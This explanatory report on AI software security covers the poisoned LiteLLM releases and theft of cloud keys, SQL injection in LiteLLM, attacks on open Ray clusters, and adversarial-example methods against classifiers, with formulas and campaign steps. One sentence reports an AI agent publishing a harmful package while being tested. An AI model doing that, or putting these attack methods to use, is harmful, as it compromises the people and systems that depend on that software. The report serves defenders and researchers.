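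Two other checks could have revealed the problem. The first was of the container image's build records, which listed the lookalike repository as the source. A person might well overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that accepted only "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the image. The second was of provenance, a verifiable record of how and from what source a release was built. In spring, LiteLLM had planned to add this, but it would have helped only if users had checked the source name and the attacker had been unable to falsify the record.

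The other check is to compare the package with its public source code. IT-Administrator reports that the official source for version 1.107.0 did not contain the malware, so a comparison would have revealed the added files. LiteLLM had made this comparison for earlier releases after the March attack. A retailer that installs hundreds of packages could hardly do this by hand for every update, and some differences are normal because the build process adds files.

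LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to Sigstore's method of signing without a stored key on 15 November. The switch is an improvement, but it probably would not have stopped the October attack by itself, because the attacker used the genuine pipeline, which would still have produced a valid signature.

Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected in October. In *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) announced another private service that would give organisations early access to fixes for the most serious vulnerabilities. They argued that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a public fix to work out how to exploit the original flaw. However, the service addresses accidental flaws, and a private registry still needs a trustworthy pipeline.

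### How many people installed the October release?

A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that LiteLLM's weekly downloads are spread evenly and that everyone who downloaded it during the attack received the malicious version. PyPI offered that version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, which is 104 minutes:

23,000,000 downloads ÷ 10,080 minutes in a week ≈ 2,282 downloads per minute

2,282 × 104 ≈ 237,000 downloads

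The security firm Wiz used public download statistics to put the actual number at about 49,000, roughly a fifth of the estimate, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The main reason is probably that many projects pin an older version or have other requirements that exclude the newest one. Traffic also varies during the day, so the estimate is an upper limit only if downloads at that hour were no higher than average.

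The number of victims could be lower or higher than the 49,000 downloads. An automated build may download the same package many times a day, and security firms download new packages to examine them. But the figure excludes the Docker images, and a company that downloaded a single copy could have installed it on hundreds of machines. The Vanguard USA cites another outlet's statement that the attack probably hit tens of thousands of users, but a download count cannot establish that.

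The length of exposure also depends on the source and the registry:

| Where users got version 1.107.0 | Available until (UTC) | Length of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, according to LiteLLM | 13:23 | 104 minutes |
| PyPI, according to Wiz | 13:20 | 101 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 13:51 | 125 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 14:20 | 154 minutes |

The three-minute disagreement about PyPI changes the estimate by only about 7,000 downloads. The longer exposure on Docker Hub is more serious for deployers whose systems automatically fetch the image tagged "latest". The official Docker image protected its users in March, but in October it was one of the ways the malware reached them.

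Several security firms identified the attack within six minutes of publication, according to TecnoAndroid, but removal took much longer. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06 UTC, and PyPI quarantined the package 77 minutes later. Jensen and Wang say that LiteLLM learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. The Docker images took longer to remove because colleagues had to wake the people with registry access.

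The same calculation for March, using ITPro's figure of 95 million downloads a month, gives about 88,000 downloads in the 40 minutes before quarantine. This is also probably well above the number of infected machines, but it shows how quickly a package this popular can spread, even when PyPI responds within the hour.

### What happened to the stolen credentials

Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, suffered a breach linked to the March compromise, and Meta paused its work with the company. Losing a major customer's confidence could cost a business like Mercor more than replacing the stolen keys.

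The wider effects of the March campaign took months to emerge. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, another security company, counted nearly 2,500 exposed organisations, while SOCRadar (2026) reported more than 2,500, along with about 434,000 files from automated builds.

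The figures agree well, but finding a company's domain in the archive does not establish that anyone broke into its systems. A file might contain only an old password, or mention the company because a supplier worked with it.

Sources also disagree about how much of the data came through LiteLLM. Help Net Security describes the archive as the result of the LiteLLM attack, while The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* attributes the exposure of thousands of organisations to the Trivy compromise. Trivy plausibly played a major role, given the large number of build files, because companies routinely run the scanner in their builds and its malicious version came out five days before the LiteLLM packages. Both attacks also used the same kind of credential-stealing malware, according to Snyk, so it may be hard to tell which data each one stole. The figure of 2,500 organisations is therefore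 better read as a total for the campaign than as a count of LiteLLM's victims.

In October, the attacker began testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the data left the victims' machines, according to Wiz. The keys came from build servers and Kubernetes machines, and the attacker checked whether they gave access to AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. Researchers call the unauthorized use of someone else's account to run AI models "LLMjacking". The account owner pays for every request and may notice only when the bill arrives.

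In a few cases, the attacker went further and listed the accounts, permissions and access keys in the victim's cloud system. This could have been preparation for a larger theft, although Wiz's findings do not show that one followed. The malware also tried to read provider keys from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. Socket warned that the code proves the attacker's intent, but not that the attack succeeded against any particular company.

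The delay between theft and use gave deployers some time to react. If the first infections came soon after 11:39 UTC, testing of the stolen keys would have begun a little after 16:00, nearly three hours after PyPI blocked the package. A retailer that had replaced its keys by then would have made the stolen copies useless. Removing the package alone would have stopped new thefts from that machine but left the copied keys working.

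It would have been difficult to find out exactly which keys to replace, because the malware encrypted the data before sending it. Recorded network traffic could show that data had left, but not what it contained. The safe response was to replace every credential the infected machine could reach, as researchers at the security company Aikido advised.

Another part of the October malware regularly checked a file on GitHub for the address of a server from which to download more code. Researchers saw only test values in the file before GitHub removed it, according to Ankura (2026). The attacker may have kept this as a way back into infected machines. Ankura also reports that nobody has established a link between the October attack and TeamPCP, so different groups may have carried out the two attacks on LiteLLM.

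### Other poisoned packages

Attackers also poisoned AI software other than LiteLLM in 2026. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido discovered a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of the package that Python programs use to connect to models from Mistral AI, a French developer. Its malware ran only when a program imported the package, whereas the malware in the October version of LiteLLM ran the next time Python started.

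LiteLLM's gateway can send requests to Mistral's models, but this attack did not affect it because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the compromised package. Its developers had to write and maintain a little more code, but they had one fewer supplier to trust. A company running LiteLLM could still have been affected if another program in the same environment imported the malicious version.

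Poisoned releases of software from Tensorlake, which supplies infrastructure for AI agents, appeared in October 2026. Poisoned releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, followed in November. An AI agent also published a harmful package to a public registry that year while being tested, so such packages do not always come from human attackers.

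## What happens when AI software has an ordinary security flaw?

An ordinary security flaw in AI software can let an attacker break in without tampering with the software. The published version is genuine, has a valid signature and matches its source code, so the checks that could expose a poisoned release do not reveal the flaw. The flaw comes from a mistake or a risky design choice by the developers, and the danger remains until the deployer installs a fixed version or moves the program out of the attacker's reach.

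A deployer can avoid a malicious release and still be exposed by an ordinary security flaw. After the poisoned releases of March 2026, LiteLLM published version 1.83.0 from its rebuilt pipeline. That version contained no malware, but it had a flaw in the code that checks API keys, as did all versions from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A company that installed 1.83.0 and kept it would have avoided the malicious release in October, but an outsider who could reach its gateway might have been able to read its database.

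### The flaw in LiteLLM's key check

LiteLLM's gateway looks up the API key from each request in a database before deciding whether to pass the request to a model. It built the lookup command, written in a database language called SQL, by pasting the caller's key into the command's text. This allowed an attack called SQL injection, in which a caller could send a string that ended the key early and continued with SQL commands, which the database would then carry out. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-42208, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

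The attack needed no password because the flaw was in the step that decides who gets access. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes the tables a successful query could read. One held the keys that the gateway issues to a company's own staff and programs, including the master key. Another held the company's credentials for outside model providers. A third held the gateway's environment variables, which typically include the login details for the database. An intruder could use a stolen gateway key from any address, because LiteLLM does not tie keys to a location by default.

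The Hacker News reported that an attacker could also change the database, but Clark describes only queries that read from it. LiteLLM said the practical impact depended on the deployment's configuration, network exposure, database permissions and stored data. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw by sending the caller's key to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the key as part of the command.

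### How soon the attackers came

A participant in LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, found the mistake. LiteLLM released the fix first and then published an advisory. Clark's timeline for April 2026 gives these times in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 April, 21:14 | LiteLLM publishes the advisory on its repository's security page |
| Friday 24 April, 16:17 | GitHub lists it in its global database, which feeds automated alerts |
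| Sunday 26 April, 04:24 | Sysdig sees the first attempt to exploit the flaw |

The widely reported figure of 36 hours is the time from the global listing to the first attempt. The gap from LiteLLM's own advisory was five days and seven hours, so an engineer who watched the repository's security page would have had almost four more days. The 36-hour figure still applies to a company that relied on automated alerts, and most of those hours fell on a weekend. LiteLLM's list of posts dates its blog post about the flaw to 29 April, three days after the first attempt.

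The attacker went straight to the three valuable tables and ignored the rest. When the ordinary spelling of one table's name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with LiteLLM's unusual capitalisation. Clark infers that the attacker either had read the public source code beforehand or had help from a language model.

But Sysdig did not see a successful theft. The attacker tried to create new gateway keys without logging in, and Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards. Clark stresses that he is reporting a fast and precise attempt, not a confirmed compromise. Sysdig sees only traffic that reaches the systems it monitors, so there may have been earlier attempts.

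Clark advises deployers to assume that any gateway exposed to the internet while running an affected version was compromised, and to replace every key it held. LiteLLM recommends the milder step of searching the database's query history for signs of an attack. That works only if the deployer kept the history, so replacing the keys is safer.

### Ray: a flaw or a feature?

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a group of machines, called a cluster. Its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. Users send programs to the cluster through the Jobs API, an interface in Ray's dashboard. The interface did not check who was sending them, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run any program on the cluster.

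Researchers reported this and four other flaws in 2023. TechTarget reported that Anyscale fixed four of them but called the fifth a feature. Ray is meant to run code that users submit, and its documentation says that operators must provide the security around it. According to Oligo Security, which sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, Anyscale accepted that Ray should eventually check users' permissions. Anyscale postponed the change because it would be complex and might break existing programs.

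Oligo objected that many users had never heard of the risk. Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged them to make the dashboard available on every network interface, which can put it on the public internet. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8, but its catalogue entry was labelled "disputed", and many scanners skip such entries.

Anyscale is right that Ray did what its documentation described, and a cluster on a properly closed network was safe from outsiders. Anyscale's position is weaker if its deployment guide led users to ignore the warning. For deployers, the label meant that a scanner might not flag the flaw and that there was no fixed version to install. The main vulnerability databases now list the flaw. GitLab's entry links to Ray documentation on token authentication, so Ray evidently now offers some form of login.

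### What attackers did with open clusters

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had broken into hundreds of Ray clusters, containing thousands of servers. The attackers used the processors to mine cryptocurrency and stole scrambled copies of passwords. They could also have read database passwords and keys for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Some machines held Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker start the kind of supply-chain attack described earlier, by replacing a company's published models. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists affected sectors including education, cryptocurrency and biopharma.

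Oligo estimated that the machines attackers might have compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It put the highest annual price of renting one such machine at $858,480, and at that price a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The estimate is best read as the value of the hardware within the attackers' reach, not as the victims' losses.

A different group attacked Ray clusters in 2025, as Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe. The group worked roughly as follows:

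1. It sent a small test job to addresses across the internet. Any server that ran the job contacted the attackers, and so identified itself as vulnerable.
2. It submitted a second job to find out how many processors the cluster had.
3. It used Ray's own scheduler to run malware on every machine in the cluster.
4. It mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of the processing power, leaving enough for the owner's work to avoid suspicion. It also hid its use of the graphics processors, so Ray's dashboard showed them as idle.
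5. It used the captured clusters to look for more victims.

Some of the attackers' scripts killed any other program that used more than a quarter of a processor, mainly to remove rival miners, but this could also stop the owner's work. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another server, the researchers found that the attackers had access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers also stole a password that gave full control of a production database.

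Takedowns barely slowed the campaign. GitLab removed the attackers' repository on 5 November, but they had a new one on GitHub by 10 November. When GitHub blocked that account a week later, they opened another within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only some of these servers as vulnerable or compromised, and others were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The size of the increase is uncertain because their report also describes it as tenfold, which would imply a starting figure of about 20,000 rather than a few thousand.

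### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many servers

In ShadowMQ, developers copied unsafe code from one project to another. Large inference servers run as several processes that exchange messages, often through the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and rebuilds the object inside it using pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. If the connection accepts messages from anyone, an attacker can send one that runs commands on the server.

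Oligo Security found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. In SGLang, the vulnerable file opened with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. A company would not have found the connection by checking its list of dependencies, because copied code is not listed as a package.

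The developers fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with a format that stores only data, and Modular did much the same. NVIDIA kept pickle but added a check that the sender holds a secret key. The vLLM project made a newer engine the default, so a company that deliberately kept the old one may have stayed vulnerable. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework, had none.

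The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the original flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3, so deployers who ranked these flaws by severity could have reached different decisions about the same mistake.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Oligo demonstrated the attack on the NVIDIA and Modular software but reported no criminal use of it. ShadowMQ was a serious weakness in widely used software, though there is much less evidence of harm than for Ray.

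### Why AI serving software is open to attack

People in the field offer several reasons for this kind of exposure. They fit the three cases unevenly:

| Proposed reason | LiteLLM's key check | Ray's Jobs API | ShadowMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast releases | Plausible but unproven | No, the design was deliberate | Yes, developers borrowed code to move quickly |
| Interfaces built for trusted networks | No, the flaw was in the login check | Yes | Yes |
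| Code execution offered as a feature | No | Yes | Partly, because pickle allows it |
| Valuable graphics processors | No, the prize was credentials | Yes | They would be a prize, but nobody has reported an attack |

LiteLLM has had about 1,420 releases, or one every 17 hours, according to releasealert.dev's *BerriAI/litellm*, although many were development builds that few companies would run. None of the accounts of this SQL injection flaw attributes it to haste, and programmers were making such mistakes long before AI gateways existed. Frequent releases may do more harm after a flaw is fixed, by making it hard for deployers to tell which update is urgent. LiteLLM has tried to make this easier. In *May Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer told users that version 1.84.1 contained all the security fixes from the previous four weeks.

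The assumption of a trusted network explains more. Ray's developers expected users to isolate the cluster, and the ZeroMQ connections likewise accepted messages without checking who had sent them. LiteLLM's gateway did check, but keeping it on an internal network would still have blocked the attackers Sysdig saw. The retailer's gateway needs to accept requests only from the retailer's own programs, so it doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. That precaution would have kept outsiders from reaching any of the three flaws, but it wouldn't have stopped an attacker already inside the network.

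Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-30623, is a better example of code execution as a feature. It came from an Anthropic toolkit for connecting models to outside tools. The toolkit ran any command that a program passed to it. LiteLLM said that only someone with a valid gateway key could reach the affected code, so an attack by a stranger was much less likely than with the SQL injection.

Criminals look for these machines partly because they contain expensive processors, but that doesn't explain why the machines have flaws. The attackers on Ray wanted processors and also took credentials. A gateway needs no graphics processor and is worth attacking for its keys alone.

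### Should a fix be private at first?

In April, LiteLLM followed the usual practice of preparing a fix in confidence and telling everyone once it was available. For the most severe flaws, users of its private registry now get the fix before LiteLLM publishes the patch and the advisory. The registry opened on 12 November 2026, according to LiteLLM's list of posts, 16 days after the company announced it.

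The argument for the private stage rests on LiteLLM's claim about AI agents and public fixes. A patch to open-source software shows exactly which lines have changed, so once it is published, attackers may exploit the flaw before many users install the patch. Organisations that have already installed it are protected from the flaw. LiteLLM has promised to make every fix public eventually.

The April attack supports part of this argument. It began within two days of the global listing, and the attacker seems to have needed only the advisory and the public source code. But the fix had been public since before 20 April, and Sysdig saw no attempts until the advisory had reached the global database, so the announcement may have mattered more to attackers than the patch. It is also unclear whether they used AI. Clark mentions it as one of two explanations, and Lumelsky and Elbaz infer from the style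 of the comments that a language model wrote some of the code used against Ray. Neither shows that an AI tool turned a patch into an attack.

One argument for immediate publication is that users left out of the private stage cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. An advisory would let them disconnect the gateway from the internet within minutes, before they could install the fix. Private fixes can also leak. An attacker who obtained one, perhaps by breaking into a customer's systems, could compare it with the previous version as easily as if it were public, while the excluded users remained unaware.

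Attackers may also find a flaw before its developers announce it. The earliest intrusion that Oligo Security found on a Ray cluster dates from 5 September 2023, about two months before Anyscale disclosed the flaws. The example is imperfect because Ray's documentation had never hidden the lack of a login.

Openness also helps to get flaws fixed properly. Outsiders found several of LiteLLM's flaws. The security firm Veria Labs discovered that the gateway identified some users by only the first 20 characters of their login tokens, which different users' tokens can share. LiteLLM (2026) explained that an attacker could forge a token and take over another user's session, but only if an optional login method was turned on. Two independent researchers reported another way past the login, and LiteLLM had to strengthen its first fix in later versions. Fewer people can check a private fix for gaps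 like that. In cases like ShadowMQ, developers who have copied a project's code also need a public warning to learn that they have copied its flaw.

An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 1,000 companies run a vulnerable gateway, and the 300 that use the private registry all install the fix during the private stage. Suppose also that after any public announcement, half of the remaining companies upgrade before attacks begin.

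- With immediate publication, half of the 1,000 companies upgrade in time and 500 are still vulnerable when the attacks start.
- With a private stage, half of the other 700 upgrade in time and 350 are still vulnerable.

The private stage protects 150 more companies, but only if no attacker learns of the flaw before it ends. If one does, 700 companies are open to attack without knowing it, and their risk grows with each extra day of secrecy. A private stage is easier to justify if it is short and most deployers can join it. It is hardest to justify when there are already signs of an attack, because secrecy then mainly helps the attacker.

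## How do small changes to an input make a model err, and does this work outside the laboratory?

An attacker can make a model err by slightly changing every part of an input in whichever direction raises the model's error, so that thousands of tiny effects add up. Researchers have done this to products in use, including a car's sign recognition and part of Gmail's malware checks. In recorded attacks, criminals have mostly used cruder methods.

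Adversarial examples work even on models trained without tampering, whereas the sticky note on the BadNets stop sign needs a backdoor. Checking the supplier or cleaning the training data therefore does not prevent adversarial attacks.

### How tiny changes add up

The attacker solves this problem, at least approximately:

choose δ to make L(f(x + δ, θ), y) as large as possible, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

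As in the formula for planting a backdoor, x is the input, y the right answer, f the model's output, θ its weights and L the loss. The change δ has one entry for each number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and ε is the most any of those numbers may change. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss, which training lowers by adjusting the weights.

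A linear model shows why a small ε can be enough. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding δ shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then contributes ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. If a filter blocks every image that scores above 0, an image that scored 0.8 would score −0.2 and get through, although no number in it had changed by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03 if every weight had size 0.1. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, and even a small colour photograph has over 150,000.

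The sum above explains how small changes can accumulate, but why trained networks err so readily is less settled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. If the 2014 explanation were complete, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay on different pieces, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

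### Four ways to find the change

In a neural network, the attacker can replace the weights w with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number increases. Training software already computes gradients, so this takes one extra pass through the model. The one-step method, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of L at x)

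In the 2014 experiments, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The gradient changes as the input moves, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates each time. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give the update as:

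xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of L at xₜ))

The "Clip" operation pulls back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attacker usually starts with a slightly randomised copy of the input.

An attacker without the model's weights can use its outputs to guide an attack. Square Attack, for example, tries random square patches of noise on an image and uses the model's confidence scores to guide the search. Other query attacks need only the final label. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and uses its gradients to find an input that fools it. That input often fools the target too, because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to have similar gradients.

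| Method | Access the attacker needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | The model's weights | One step may not be enough |
| Repeated gradient | The model's weights | More computation |
| Queries that return scores | Permission to submit many inputs and see the confidence scores | The queries look alike, so the owner may notice them |
| Queries that return labels | Permission to submit many inputs and see the answers | Each answer reveals less |
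| Transfer | Similar training data, or a similar open model | The result may not fool the target |

Eykholt and colleagues attacked a small image classifier and let each attack continue until it worked. PGD took about seven queries on average and Square Attack about 63.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Laboratory studies have often targeted traffic signs, since an attacker could cheaply print a pattern and stick it on a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported deceiving one commercial system under real driving conditions. A larger study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested three published attacks on four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States.

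The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars. The researchers designed stickers for each attack using two openly available models as substitutes for the cars' own, then drove each car past the altered signs three times. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the others only one, which gave 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two worked on every run, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between models. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars.

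Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original code was public. Flaws in the rebuilt versions probably don't explain the failures, because on the models used in the original papers, two of the attacks performed about as well as published and the third did better.

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory was a major factor. They showed each car an ordinary sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from a car that remembers signs, a sticker must work at every moment when the camera might recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it works at all ten on only about 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰).

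Memory has the opposite effect on fake signs, because the car needs to recognize a fake only once to remember it. A fake with a 10% chance of being recognized at each of the ten moments would register on 65% of drives. The researchers did not try fake signs on the cars, so their low success rate is weak evidence about that threat.

Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the vulnerable car had it. A simpler explanation is that most of the patterns did not transfer to the cars' models, which the researchers could not inspect. The tests also took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. The results are good evidence that published success rates overstate the danger to cars in general, but the two attacks that worked reliably show that a particular product can be very vulnerable.

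### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

An attack is much easier when the target's weights are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in Gmail. Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known malware and then identifies the file type to choose a scanner. One of the programs that identify the type is a small neural network called Magika. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same weights at the time.

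The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, could therefore compute gradients on their own machines, without querying Gmail. Their method, adapted from one for attacking language models, looked for bytes they could alter without breaking the file, such as those in comments, and changed the ones that most affected Magika's output. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size, and changing 13 of them was enough to make it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats.

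That percentage measures how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. To test Gmail itself, the researchers used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had already missed. They also had to remove its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. Gmail delivered the altered file to the researchers' second account. The file would open normally on one version of Linux, but a victim using another system might have to restore the extension first.

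Even so, the test shows how a minor model can weaken a larger system. The attackers did not have to defeat the PDF scanner, because Magika no longer sent the file to it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems includes a fraud against a Chinese tax authority. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people began the scheme in 2018 and collected $77 million. MITRE (2023) calls it an adversarial attack on face recognition. The fraudsters used an app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike moving faces, then fed these to the tax system through a phone modified to bypass its camera. This let them pose as other people, set up a shell company and issue false invoices.

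Eykholt and colleagues count the fraud as a real case of evasion but describe it as closer to brute force. It also differs from an adversarial example because the model received a convincing picture of the right person's face. The system failed because it could not detect that nobody was in front of the camera. This weakness persists. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that a test team at iProov, a biometrics company, used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass a mobile identity check under a false identity.

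MITRE also lists a 2019 bypass of Cylance's AI malware detector, in which researchers made the detector accept malware by adding text from a harmless program to the end of the file. The added text changed the file a good deal but not its behaviour, which is all an attacker needs to preserve.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that simple tactics like these are typical. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, they found old tricks such as blurred or cropped images and misspelt words.

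Their explanation is that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources, which is rarely a gradient-based one. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The team that submitted first used 608 queries and came third. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm. Yet researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries and ignore working time.

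Apruzzese and colleagues add that a model is usually one of several layers. Facebook's spam detection begins with layers that block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Relatively few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom.

Eykholt and colleagues similarly criticize unrealistic assumptions. One published attack would let a hospital employee hide improper access to patient records. Even the version for an attacker with limited knowledge required accurate information about roughly 24,700 record requests a week, whereas a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would know of about 140. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that academics carried out some supposedly real attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to carry them out.

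The evidence that real attackers don't use gradients is incomplete, however. The phishing sample contained pages that had made the detector uncertain, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Incident databases can also miss gradient attacks, because a company that finds a misclassified file can't easily tell whether its author used gradients or guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their answer. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited their finding of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to evade intrusion detection.

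In the most direct reply, Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals have seldom used gradients, but argue that gradients were the easier route in Gmail's case because changing a few bytes took less work than disguising malware from a specialised scanner. Their attack supports the economic argument that attackers choose the easiest method, but weakens the usual conclusion that they will therefore avoid gradients. Using gradients takes a lot of work when the attacker has to reconstruct a hidden model, but little when the model is free to download.

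An attacker can also reconstruct a model if its owner reveals too much. Proofpoint, an email security company, used to include its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent large numbers of emails through the filter, used the scores to train a substitute model, and then designed messages that evaded the real filter. A deployer can prevent that kind of leak without changing the model.

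### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the best-established defence. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs:

choose θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of [the largest L(f(x + δ, θ), y) with |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem described earlier. Solving it exactly would be too slow, so developers usually approximate it with a few steps of PGD, but training still takes much more computation.

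Eykholt and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. PGD cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 93.07% to 2.25%. The adversarially trained version was 51.59% accurate under attack, but only 82.60% accurate on unaltered images.

Larger models and more training data improve accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a fixed combination of strong attacks. *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces its table from about 2024. The top model, whose training included 50 million synthetic images, scored 93.27% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 71.07% under attack. Newer models may well have passed it. The best models trained without regard to attacks get about 99% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right,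 so robustness lowered this model's accuracy on them by roughly six percentage points. It misclassified almost 7% of images without any attack, and the attacks caused errors on another 22%.

The protection also depends on the size of the changes used in training. Nasr and colleagues adversarially trained a version of Magika. Training it on changes of up to 10 bytes reduced its accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training it on changes of up to 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model had trained on succeeded nearly every time, and they have little reason to stay within such a limit, since nobody looks at the bytes of a PDF. With the lower accuracy, Gmail would also have misrouted many more harmless files every day, so the team did not pursue this defence.

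### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for each prediction. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the input to change that answer. In its simplest form, the certified radius is:

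R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability of the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how quickly the noisy answers can change. If the attacker moves the input by a distance r, the probability of the original answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). If r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), this lower bound stays above one half, so no other answer can be more likely.

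More noise does not always increase the radius. If doubling σ to 1 reduced p to 0.7, the radius would fall to 0.52. The defender can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Each prediction also requires many runs of the model.

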